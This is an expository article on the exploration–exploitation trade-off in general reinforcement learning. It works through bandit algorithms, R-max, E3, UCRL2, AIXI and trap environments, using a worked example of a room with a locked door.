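# Exploration and exploitation for general agents in partially observable, non-Markovian environments

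## The setting: agents, histories and unknown environments

The exploration–exploitation trade-off is the choice between exploiting an option whose results a decision-maker already knows and exploring one that might turn out better or worse. The decision-maker explores partly for the possible reward and partly for what the attempt will reveal. *Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, treats exploration as an investment in which the agent accepts an expected loss now to gain information that leads to better choices later.

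In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most of its theory assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its situation and can return to the same situation many times. General reinforcement learning drops both assumptions. The definitions in this section come from work that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter began in 2000. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets them out at length, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses them almost unchanged.

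### Actions, percepts and histories

At each step the agent chooses an action from a finite set and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each possible history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment gives the probability of every possible percept for each history and next action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of any history, which is the product of the probabilities of each action and percept given everything that came before it.

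In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor commands and data packets, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. This setup treats the agent as separate from the environment and able to affect it only through actions. That is accurate for a chess program but not really for a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts in, though most of the literature makes this simplification anyway.

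### A door with a ten-press code

Suppose an agent is in a room with a chair, a closed door and a lock with two buttons. Sitting in the chair gives a reward of 0.5 per step and leaves the lock as it is. Pressing a button gives a reward of 0. The lock checks presses in groups of ten. If a group matches the code, the door opens and every later step gives a reward of 1. If not, the lock clears and starts a new group. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes.

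Suppose first that a display shows how many presses the lock has read in the current group and whether all of them were right. The next percept then depends only on the latest observation and action, so the environment is Markovian (a Markov decision process, or MDP). The display also makes the code easy to find. With two buttons, the first wrong press in a group reveals the right one for that position, so the agent needs at most ten failed groups and one correct group, or 110 presses in all.

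Without the display, the agent sees a closed door after every press, whether its first nine presses were correct or its first was wrong. The lock is still in one of twenty states, but the percepts no longer show which one. This makes the environment a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent has to remember its own presses, and in the worst case it has to try all 1,024 codes, which takes 10,240 presses, with no sign of progress before the last one.

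A general environment need not have a finite hidden state. The lock might compute a new code after each failure from the full record of presses. Leike notes that such a lock can still be described as a POMDP by treating every history as a separate state. But histories only get longer, so no state in that description recurs. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about systems in real use, where the agent cannot return to a past history and rarely has the freedom, assumed in MDP theory, to reset or revisit states.

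Some situations that the agent cannot revisit may also do damage that it cannot repair. A lock that jams permanently after the third failed attempt is a trap, a part of the environment where the agent loses reward it can never recover. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives losing an arm as a real-world example.

Rewards can depend on the past even in everyday situations. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings in a row. The reward for tonight's pizza depends on what the diner chose last night, which the diner has to remember because there are no observations.

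### Value and the effective horizon

The value of a policy after a given history is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under geometric discounting, the most common kind, a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now, for some fixed discount γ below 1:

V = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to one, so a policy that receives a reward of 0.5 at every step has value 0.5. Without discounting, the sum of rewards over an infinite future could be infinite. Lattimore and Hutter also mention a more philosophical reading, in which the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care about anything after that. Its expected life is ten steps when γ = 0.9 and a hundred when γ = 0.99.

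In the room with the door, an agent that already knows the code must go ten steps without reward to open the door, so the value of opening it is γ¹⁰, which is 0.35 at discount 0.9 and 0.90 at discount 0.99. Sitting in the chair has value 0.5, so at discount 0.9 the best policy is to stay there, even when the agent knows the code.

The effective horizon is the number of future steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the discount weight. Under geometric discounting with factor γ, the fraction of the weight beyond the next k steps is γᵏ, so the horizon is the smallest k for which γᵏ ≤ ε. At ε = 0.01, this gives 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99. Any two policies that agree over those steps differ in value by at most 0.01. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Hutter remarks that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly not for chess.

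One way around this is to use a discount whose effective horizon grows with the agent's age. Each time step k gets its own weight, replacing the single factor γ, and the value after a history is normalised by the total weight remaining. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the weight remaining from step k onward is exactly 1/k, so half of it lies in the next k steps and 99 per cent in the next 99k. Hutter finds this choice appealing because it sets no time scale in advance, and compares it with people, who at age k perhaps do not plan more than k years ahead. In the room, an agent with these weights that knows the code does best to sit for 23 steps and start pressing on the twenty-fourth. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports the same pattern in a running program, where an agent with a growing horizon at first took an instant reward, then later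 switched to a delayed one and stayed with it.

The agent in the room planned from the start to switch at step 24. Lattimore and Hutter proved that plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if the weights used at each later age are the original weights multiplied by a common factor. A window that slides along with the agent does not meet this condition. They describe an agent that counts only the current reward and the next one, and that can collect a reward only once. The reward grows while the agent waits, from 1/2 now to 2/3 after one step and 3/4 after two. At every step the agent prefers to wait one more, so it never collects anything. An agent with a geometric discount of 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4.

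### Prior, posterior and mixture

An agent that does not know its environment can keep a list of candidate environments, possibly infinite, and assign each a prior probability. The usual assumption is that the true environment is on the list with a prior probability above zero, a condition known as a grain of truth. This assumption is less restrictive when the list is broad, for example when it contains every environment that a computer could simulate.

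The Bayesian mixture, written ξ, is the average of the candidates with the prior probabilities as weights. It is itself an environment, so a policy has a value in it. After a history h, the posterior probability of a candidate ν is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

where w(ν) is its prior probability and ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that the candidate and the mixture give to the percepts in h, with the actions held fixed. The agent's own choice of action counts as no evidence either way.

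Suppose that in environment A the lock is live, and pressing the left button produces a click with probability 3/4. In environment B the lock is dead, but stray noises sound like a click with probability 1/4. The agent suspects that the lock is dead, so it assigns prior probability 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B. It presses the left button three times and hears a click, a second click, and then nothing.

| Percepts so far | Prior × probability under A | Prior × probability under B | Sum | Posterior of A |
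|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 |
| click | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| click, click | 0.1125 | 0.05 | 0.1625 | 0.69 |
| click, click, silence | 0.0281 | 0.0375 | 0.0656 | 0.43 |

The sum in each row is the probability that the mixture assigns to those percepts. The agent never rules out either environment, because both assign nonzero probability to everything it heard. It can, however, rule out deterministic candidates. If the agent starts with probability 1/1,024 on each code, one failed group of presses permanently eliminates one code and raises the probability of each remaining code to 1/1,023.

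The Bayes-optimal agent maximises value in the mixture. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the policy with the highest value in the mixture already includes any exploration that is expected, under the agent's current probabilities, to gain more reward than it gives up.

### Regret

Value measures expected reward from the agent's current history onward, while regret covers every step from the start. The regret of a policy over m steps is the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy for the true environment over those steps, minus the expected total undiscounted reward of the policy being evaluated.

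For m above 20, the best policy in the room enters the code at once and earns m − 10. An agent that sits forever earns m/2, so its regret is m/2 − 10, which grows linearly with m. An agent that tries the codes one after another and finds the right one last earns nothing for 10,240 steps and 1 per step from then on. Its regret stops growing at 10,230, so its regret per step shrinks towards zero, although its total reward doesn't overtake the sitter's until step 20,480. Theorists call such regret sublinear, and they call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm achieves sublinear regret in every environment in the class.

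The behavior that maximizes discounted value can differ from the behavior that minimizes regret. As computed above, an agent with discount 0.9 stays in its chair even when it knows the code. Its regret then grows exactly as fast as that of an agent that knows nothing and also stays seated.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object to comparing an agent with the best policy from the start. They argue that an agent that can never return to the start could not have measured that policy and can no longer carry it out. They propose to take each history the agent actually reached, compare the reward it could expect from there with the reward that some systematic change to its policy would have brought, and average the differences. In the example of the lock that jams, an agent that has jammed the lock and gone back to the chair loses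 0.5 per step forever by the ordinary measure. By Bowling and Elelimy's measure, it loses nothing on later steps, because no policy does better from where it now sits. They concede that their measure cannot rank two agents, since each agent reaches its own sequence of situations. The measure seems best suited to assessing how well an agent adapts to the situations it meets, and it penalizes the agent little for how it got into them.

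### Learning from what one does

The sitter also shows that an agent can learn well without acting well. Leike proves that, given a grain of truth, the value that the mixture assigns to any policy converges to that policy's true value with probability one while the agent follows it. This is on-policy learning. The sitter meets this standard because it correctly predicts the reward of 0.5 that it receives at each step.

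The theorem does not cover the value of actions that the agent does not take. In the example of the dead lock, environments A and B give the same percepts to an agent in the chair, so each step there multiplies both columns of the table by the same number and the posterior does not change. If the mixture undervalues opening the door, the agent does not try it and so never receives a percept that would correct the mixture. The agent can therefore be right in every prediction about its own future and still not use a much better policy.

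### A trade with a way back

The smallest case in which exploring can mean giving up reward has two options. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), a review, uses the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines, to introduce the conflict between collecting reward and gathering data. Here is a version in which one pull of the unknown option reveals what it will always give. The known option gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The unknown option gives 1 at every step with probability p, and otherwise gives 0 at every step. The agent can return to the known option at any time.

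Staying with the known option has value 0.5. If the agent tries the other one, then with probability p it finds the good case and stays, for a value of 1. With probability 1 − p it earns 0 for one step and goes back, for a value of γ · 0.5. The value of trying is therefore

p + (1 − p) · γ/2

and this is more than 1/2 exactly when

p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

At discount 0.9 the threshold is 1/11, and at discount 0.99 it is 1/101. An agent that cared only about the next reward would want p above 1/2. The patient agent accepts much worse odds because it loses half a unit of reward only once if it fails, but gains half a unit at every step from then on if it succeeds.

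An agent that knew in advance which case held would have value p + (1 − p)/2. This exceeds the value of trying by (1 − p)(1 − γ)/2, which is the loss from not knowing. It equals the probability of wasting a step, 1 − p, times the weighted reward lost on that step, (1 − γ)/2. With p = 0.2 and discount γ = 0.9, the informed agent has value 0.60 and the uninformed one 0.56.

Trying one code at the door takes ten steps without reward. If the agent then returns to the chair for good, the attempt is worthwhile only when p exceeds γ⁻¹⁰ − 1. At discount 0.99 this threshold is about 0.106, ten times the threshold for the one-step test. At discount 0.9 no probability is high enough. With all 1,024 codes equally likely, a Bayes-optimal agent leaves the chair only if its discount is above roughly 0.9998. It then searches until the door opens, because each failure makes the remaining codes a little more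 likely. Below that discount it stays in the chair forever, which is optimal given its prior and discount.

These calculations depend on information that an arbitrary environment does not supply. Somebody chose the prior that gave the probability p, and the agent knew how long a test would take and that the chair would still be there afterwards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that agents meant to succeed across a vast array of environments cannot rely on simplifications such as the Markov property, and that objective guarantees are hard to prove without them. Averaging over a prior gives an answer that holds only relative to that prior. AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for all computable environments under a prior that favours simple ones, has the highest expected reward under that prior, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that it does not have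 the highest reward in every individual environment.

In Leike's general problem, the agent should earn high reward in any environment of a given class. Leike deliberately leaves open how to weigh a gain in one environment against a loss in another. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) write in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that "it is not obvious what optimality should mean," since the agent does not know which environment it is in.

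## 1933 to 2010: exploration when every situation can be revisited

Theorists solved the bandit problem first. In this problem, an agent chooses among options, called arms, and pulling an arm changes none of them. The agent therefore faces the same choice at every step and can repeat any experiment as often as it likes.

Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, studied how to compare treatments using small samples of subjects. He proposed using each treatment with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Suppose treatment A has cured both of two patients and nobody has tried B. If every cure rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that B is better is 1/4, so the next patient gets B with probability 1/4. This rule, now known as Thompson sampling, keeps testing doubtful options but does not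 in general maximise expected reward.

In 1960 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the same conflict for machines. A controller of an unfamiliar system has to both steer it and experiment on it, which he called dual control. He showed that dynamic programming could in principle find the best compromise by starting from the last step and working backwards through every possible state of knowledge. There are usually far too many states to work through. A bandit with ten arms and up to 20 pulls of each has about 4 × 10²³, even if only successes and failures are counted.

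John Gittins, in *Bandit Processes and Dynamic Allocation Indices* (1979), showed how to avoid most of this calculation by considering one arm at a time. An arm's Gittins index is the fixed reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and pulling the arm with the freedom to switch to the fixed reward later. Take the unknown option from the previous section, which gives 1 at every step with probability p and otherwise always 0. Its index λ satisfies λ = p + (1 − p)γλ, so

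λ = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 the index is 0.71, although the expected reward of the next pull is only 0.2. Always pulling the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward. The proof relies on the other arms not changing while one is pulled. *Gittins Allocation Indices*, part of a 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, describes published tables for arms that either pay off or don't, which give the index from the numbers of trials and successes. According to the survey, the method works only for discounted reward.

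Upper confidence bounds need neither a prior nor a discount. A common version pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current step and n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. An arm whose true average is g below the best one stops looking attractive when its bonus has shrunk to about g, which takes a number of pulls proportional to ln t / g². Each pull costs g, so the regret from that arm grows like ln t / g.

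But the gap g may be tiny. With k arms and T steps, an arm gets T/k pulls on average, too few to detect an advantage much smaller than √(k/T). If one arm has an advantage of about that size, the agent fails to pull it on a constant fraction of the steps and loses about T · √(k/T) = √(kT) in total reward. So no algorithm can have regret below the order of √(kT) on every k-armed bandit, and some algorithms reach that rate up to logarithmic factors.

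### E3 and R-max

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action also determines where the agent goes next. Duff and Barto point out in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that finding the optimal learning strategy is then intractable in general, because the index method no longer applies. Random experiments can also fail badly. The most popular method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. In a corridor of n rooms where every wrong move leads back to the start, random moves take on the order of 2ⁿ steps to reach the end. In *The many faces of optimism*, Szita and Lőrincz (2008) report results for a 50-by-50 maze with the main goal in the far corner and lesser goals in two others. ε-greedy found the main goal in none of 20 runs with ε = 0.2 and in four of 20 with ε = 0.4. Their own method, which starts from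 an optimistic model, found it in all 20.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gives the full account of E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), the first algorithm proved to earn near-optimal reward in polynomial time in general MDPs. In an unknown state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. A state becomes "known" after m visits, enough to estimate accurately what each action does. With N states, at least one must become known within N(m − 1) + 1 visits to unknown states, by the pigeonhole principle. From a known state, E3 computes one plan for collecting reward within the known states and another for leaving them. At least one of these plans must be good, because if the best policy earns noticeably more than any plan confined to the known states, it must earn the difference outside them, so there must be a plan with a reasonable chance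 of leaving.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced the two plans with one. Its agent plans in a model where every state-action pair with too few trials leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent follows the best plan for the next T steps in this model, and plans again whenever a pair has enough trials to count as known.

Suppose there are three rooms in a row. Going left in room 1 keeps the agent there and gives reward 0.5, and going right in room 3 keeps it there and gives reward 1. All other moves lead to the neighbouring room and give reward 0. Outcomes are deterministic, so a room-action pair becomes known after one trial. The agent starts in room 1, plans ten steps ahead and breaks ties by going left.

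| Step | Room | Action | Tried before? | Next room | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left | no | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | right | no | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | left | no | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | right | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | right | no | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | left | no | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | right | yes | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | right | no | 3 | 1 |

At step 4 the agent knows everything about room 1. Staying there would certainly earn 5 over ten steps. In the agent's model, going right twice would earn 0 for one step and 1 for each of the other nine, a total of 9, because the agent has never gone right in room 2. It therefore goes right, although the 9 exists only in the model. The same comparison leads it back to room 3 at step 7. From step 8 on it knows all six pairs and stays in room 3. Its regret stops growing at 4.5, since the best policy would have earned 6 over the eight steps and R-max earned 1.5.

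The general proof uses the same comparison. The best plan in the optimistic model earns at least as much reward there as the best plan earns in reality, because the model only replaces unknown outcomes with better ones. The model is wrong only along paths that reach an unknown pair, so the agent's real average reward falls short of the model's prediction by at most the maximum reward times the probability of reaching such a pair. If that probability is small, the agent is doing nearly as well as possible over T steps. If it is large, the agent will probably learn something new, and there are only finitely many pairs to learn about.

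The guarantee depends on T. With T = 1, the agent in the three rooms would try both actions in room 1, return from room 2, and then stay in room 1 forever, because no other known action there gives more reward on the next step.

When outcomes are random, one trial of each state-action pair is not enough. For three states, ten-step plans and an allowed error of 0.25, the formula in Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof requires about 110 million trials of each pair. Nobody would use such a number in practice, but waiting for reliable estimates can still reduce the reward earned. In SixArms, a test task with six gambles that lead to different rewarding states, Szita and Lőrincz report a total reward of 2.8 million for R-max over 5,000 steps. Their own method, which updates its optimistic model after every visit, earned 10.0 million.

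### Diameter and regret

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measured how much reward an agent loses while it learns. Its algorithm, UCRL2, extends upper confidence bounds from single arms to whole MDPs. UCRL2 keeps the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given its data, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows that MDP's best policy. It picks again when its number of trials of some state-action pair has doubled.

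The regret depends on the diameter D. For each ordered pair of states, take the expected travel time from one to the other under the fastest policy. The diameter is the longest of these times. In the three rooms it is 2. With S states and A actions, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

Most of this comes from errors about where actions lead. After n trials of a state-action pair, the estimated transition probabilities are off by about √(S/n). These errors matter only to the extent that some states are better than others. The advantage of one state over another is at most D, because an agent in the worse state can reach the better one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 per step on the way. The expected loss from the nth trial is therefore about D√(S/n), and the losses over n trials add up to about D√(Sn).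 When T steps are spread over SA pairs, the total is at most about D√S · √(SAT) = DS√(AT).

Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) in some MDP, once T is large enough. Their example has states with reward 0 and states with reward 1, and moving between them takes about D/4 steps. One action in one of the zero-reward states is slightly more likely than any other to lead to a state with reward 1. Finding that action is like finding the best arm of a bandit with on the order of SA arms, except that each choice affects the reward for about D steps.

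The upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of about √(DS). Later work closed this gap up to logarithmic factors, as Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) describe in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*. The newer bounds replace D with h, which is the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under optimal behaviour and is never more than D. The optimal rate is √(hSAT). An algorithm from 2024 achieved this rate with feasible computation and without knowing h in advance, but only for T above h¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰, which is about 10²⁸ steps in the three rooms, where h = 2. Zamir and colleagues' algorithm needs T above h²S³A, or 216 steps in the same example. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. Zamir and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that does not know h must incur additional regret of order h²SA, which an algorithm that knows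 h can partly avoid.

Resets make learning easier. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* that an agent with S states and A actions, which starts afresh in each of K episodes and can earn at most 1 per episode, can achieve a regret of about √(SAK) plus a term that depends only on S and A, apart from logarithms, however long the episodes are. The first term matches the lower bound for bandits in which the agent sees one of S situations before each pull. Even for finite MDPs, the theory is incomplete. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have settled the basic limits only very recently, and in several models but not all.

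### Where the proofs stop working

All the MDP results above require finitely many states, so the agent has finitely many things to learn. They also require repeat visits, because the estimates improve only when the agent tries the same action in the same state again. The regret bounds for learning without resets also require that the agent can return to states it has left. If the passage from room 1 to room 2 were one-way and the rooms beyond gave no reward, R-max would still go through at step 2 and then lose 0.5 per step forever.

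For discounted reward, where an agent cannot make up for what Kearns and Singh call its "youthful mistakes", they set a weaker goal: the agent must eventually have a near-optimal policy from whatever state it is then in. Zamir and colleagues use a related measure, γ-regret, which compares the agent at each step with the best discounted value available from its current state. γ-regret can be sublinear even when the agent cannot return to earlier states, but this is because, like Bowling and Elelimy's measure, it largely leaves out how the agent reached its current state.

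UCRL2 can fail even when the agent never gets stuck. If there is a fourth room with no entrance, the diameter is infinite and the regret bound guarantees nothing. Jaksch and colleagues note that the algorithm keeps assigning such a state maximum reward and a small probability of being reached from every other state, so it fails to identify the best policy.

Hidden state causes a different failure. In the room with the ten-press code and no display, the agent sees the same closed door after every press. If it treats what it sees as the state, there is one state with three actions: sit, press left and press right.

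- R-max, with ties broken in a fixed order, presses one button until it has enough trials and then does the same with the other. It enters at most three different codes: all left, all right, and possibly one mixture where it changes over. If none of them opens the door, it concludes that both buttons are worthless and sits down for good.
- E3 takes the least-tried action, so its presses come in pairs of one left and one right. Only 32 of the 1,024 codes have that form.
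- The upper confidence bound rule above, with fixed tie-breaking, presses left and right alternately, with longer and longer rests in the chair. It enters the same code every time.
- UCRL2 repeats an action until it has doubled its number of trials, so it presses each button in longer and longer runs, and most of its codes soon consist of a single button.
- Thompson's rule, with a uniform prior on each button's chance of paying off, presses a button with probability at most 1 in 2 million after 20 failures. Trying half the codes would take 5,120 presses.
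- A Gittins agent stops pressing for good once both indices have fallen below 0.5.

Each method settles on or drifts towards sitting in the chair, which is the best policy in the wrong model. The agent then has no reason to reconsider, like the sitter in the previous section. Kearns and Singh explicitly assume that the agent can observe the state and leave partially observable environments to future work.

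The agent can avoid this mistake by treating its whole history as the state, but then no state ever recurs. Even if one trial is enough to make a state-action pair known, R-max is always in a new state where it gives every action the same maximum value, so its tie-breaking rule determines every choice. If the rule favours the chair, the agent never presses a button. E3 keeps trying arbitrary actions and no state ever becomes known, because the pigeonhole argument applies only to a finite number of states. UCRL2 meets a new state at every step, so S is at least T, and the bound of DS√(AT) is larger than T, the most that any agent could lose. The bandit methods, run separately for each history, never pull any arm twice.

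Yet the correct code stays the same, so a code that fails in one history can be ruled out in every later one. None of these algorithms can use this information, because they keep separate statistics for each state.

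## 2000 to 2010: the Bayes-optimal agent, and the proof that it stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent can apply what it learns from one failed code to every later history, because its candidates are whole environments and each percept changes the probabilities of all of them. The candidates can include environments in which no situation ever recurs. In 2000 Hutter proposed AIXI, a Bayes-optimal agent whose candidates include every environment a computer could simulate.

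### AIXI's prior and its plan

Hutter explains the choice of list in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). An agent with no prior knowledge should consider all environments, but he expects negative results at best in that much generality. He therefore assumes that the environment has some unspecified structure, which in practice means that a program can compute the environment's probabilities or at least approach them from below.

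The prior favours simple environments. Each environment ν gets a weight proportional to 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the door had a code of 1,000 presses, a short program could describe the lock whose code is "left every time", but most other codes would need a program not much shorter than the 1,000 bits it takes to list every press. AIXI would try the regular codes first. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and an unlucky choice of language can make the agent behave very badly.

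To choose an action, AIXI plans ahead in its mixture ξ. For an agent with m steps to live and no discounting, the value of the best plan is

V = max(a₁) Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [(r₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)]

where a stands for actions, e for percepts and r for the rewards they contain. This is Feldbaum's backward calculation for dual control, applied to a much longer list of possible systems. For every history that could precede the last step, the agent averages over the possible last percepts for each action and keeps the best action, and then it does the same for each earlier step. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an interactive introduction to these agents, describes it as a generalisation of minimax, the search method for games such as chess, to environments that involve chance.

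The agent explores because of the order in which its value calculation alternates maxima over actions and averages over outcomes. Suppose it has three steps left. The known option gives 0.5 per step, and the unknown one gives either 1 at every step, with probability 0.3, or 0 at every step.

| Plan | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| known, known, known | 1.5 |
| unknown, known, known | 1.3 |
| unknown, unknown, known | 1.1 |
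| unknown, unknown, unknown | 0.9 |
| unknown, then whichever option has turned out better | 1.6 |

The best plan that fixes all three actions in advance is never to explore. The plan in the last row earns more because its second action depends on the first percept. In the formula, the maximum over a₂ is to the right of the sum over e₁, so the agent chooses its second action separately for each possible first percept. With n steps left, trying the unknown option is worthwhile if it is good with probability above 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one step and 1/101 for a hundred.

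Adding an upper-confidence bonus to the Bayes-optimal value would count the benefit of information twice. Leike warns against treating the Bayes-optimal agent as one that only exploits.

AIXI is an ideal that no one could run as a program. Even in the room with the door, with three actions and three possible percepts, a 20-step plan has to cover about 10¹⁹ sequences. No program can compute AIXI's mixture exactly. Leike proved that a program can approximate AIXI in a weak sense. Its answers eventually settle on actions within any chosen ε of the best, but nobody can tell when they have settled. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, places Universal AI at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence and calls Universal AI "theoretically well understood", an understanding that includes several proofs of what such an agent cannot do.

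### Heaven and hell

In the three-step example, the agent could go back to the known option after a poor result. Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence contains the standard example of a first mistake that the agent can't undo. The example has two environments, each with actions α and β. In the first, taking α on the first step leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and taking β leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever. In the second, the effects of α and β are swapped.

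The best policy earns a total reward of m over m steps in either environment. If a policy's first action is α with probability q, its regret is qm in the first environment and (1 − q)m in the second. These add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. Choosing the first action by a fair coin toss gives a regret of m/2 in both environments, and no policy can guarantee less. Worst-case regret therefore grows linearly with m, so even this class of two environments is not learnable.

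The agent needs information before its first action, and that can only come from its prior or from outside. It learns with certainty from its first percept which environment it is in, so a better ability to learn, more data or more computing power would change nothing. The problem doesn't depend on hidden state, since each environment has just three states and the agent sees all of them. The regret bound of UCRL2 doesn't apply because no path leads out of hell, which makes the diameter infinite.

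Any larger class that contains the pair has the same problem, including AIXI's list. A Bayes-optimal agent that assigns probability 0.6 to the first environment and 0.4 to the second takes β. If the second environment is the true one, the agent's regret is m. Aslanides observes that such traps are central to many negative results about general environments.

The same thing happens to the trade between a known and an unknown option if the agent cannot return. The known option still gives 0.5 per step, and the unknown one gives 1 forever with probability p and otherwise 0 forever. Trying it now has value p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p, so the agent should try only if

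p > 1/2,

whatever its discount. Waiting doesn't help, because the known option reveals nothing about the other one. When the agent could return, a discount of 0.99 brought the threshold down to 1/101. The test gives the same information in both cases, and just as soon, but without a way back there is no later choice that could make use of it.

Between these cases lie the ones where the way back is long. If a failed attempt costs L steps without reward before the agent is back at the known option, the threshold is

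p > (1 − γᴸ)/(2 − γᴸ).

| Steps lost after a failure | Threshold at discount 0.9 | Threshold at discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| no return | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For an agent with discount 0.9, a detour of a hundred steps is practically a trap.

### Why its predictions come true

The agent does learn to predict its own rewards within whatever part of the environment it reaches. This is the on-policy convergence described earlier. Hutter proved a weaker form, convergence in mean. Leike's proof of the stronger form has three steps.

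The mixture is an average that includes the true environment μ with weight w(μ), so it gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. The mixture's total expected error over the agent's entire life, measured by the logarithm of μ's probability divided by the mixture's, is therefore at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits. This bound is 2.3 bits if the true environment had prior probability 0.2, and 10 bits if it was one of 1,024 equally likely codes.

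The second step extends this from single percepts to the whole future. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 implies that, under the policy the agent is following, the mixture's probabilities for all future events converge to those of the true environment with probability one. Finally, since values lie between 0 and 1, two sets of probabilities that differ by at most ε on every event give values that differ by at most ε.

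The argument does not require situations to recur. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on the same kind of convergence in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. They stress that it holds even when the future differs from the past, provided the truth is among the agent's candidates. Averaging is not essential either, since Leike proves the same result for an agent that relies at each step on the one environment that best balances simplicity and fit.

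The theorem concerns the gap between the predicted value of the agent's policy and its true value. Whether the agent acts well depends on a second gap, between that true value and the best value available from the same history. If the second gap shrinks to zero in every environment of a class, the agent is asymptotically optimal in that class. Aslanides notes that AIXI has the property described by the theorem but is not asymptotically optimal. The same is true of the agent in the chair at discount 0.99.

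### The self-optimising theorem

Hutter asked when the second gap closes for a Bayes-optimal agent. It can close in every candidate environment only if some policy closes it in all of them, and Hutter proved in 2002 that for average reward this condition is also sufficient. He calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward over m steps approaches the best possible average in every candidate environment as m grows. If such a policy exists, the average reward of the Bayes-optimal agent that plans for m steps also approaches the best possible average in every candidate environment.

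The proof takes a few lines. Let Δ be the average loss per step of the good policy, weighted over the candidates by their prior probabilities. The Bayes-optimal agent has the highest prior-weighted reward of all policies, so its own weighted loss is at most Δ. That weighted loss is a sum of terms none of which is negative, and one of them is w(μ) times its loss in the true environment. Therefore

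loss in μ ≤ Δ / w(μ),

and if Δ goes to zero, so does the loss.

In the room with 1,024 equally likely codes, a policy that tries one code after another loses 5,115 units of reward on average, compared with an agent that knows the code. Over a lifespan of a billion steps, this is about 0.000005 per step. Multiplying by 1,024 bounds the Bayes-optimal agent's loss at about 0.005 per step. The bound is crude, since a Bayes-optimal agent with that lifespan also searches through the codes and never loses more than 10,230 in total. But the theorem applies even though the room is only partially observable. It gives no useful bound for the heaven-and-hell pair, because no policy does well in both environments.

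The version for discounted value is easier to misread, and according to Leike its original statement, which is vague about where the histories come from, has caused much confusion. Suppose a policy π is acting in the true environment μ, and there are policies π₁, π₂, … such that if πₜ takes over from π at step t, its value from then on approaches the best value in every candidate environment as t grows. Then the value of a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over from π at step t also approaches the best value in μ.

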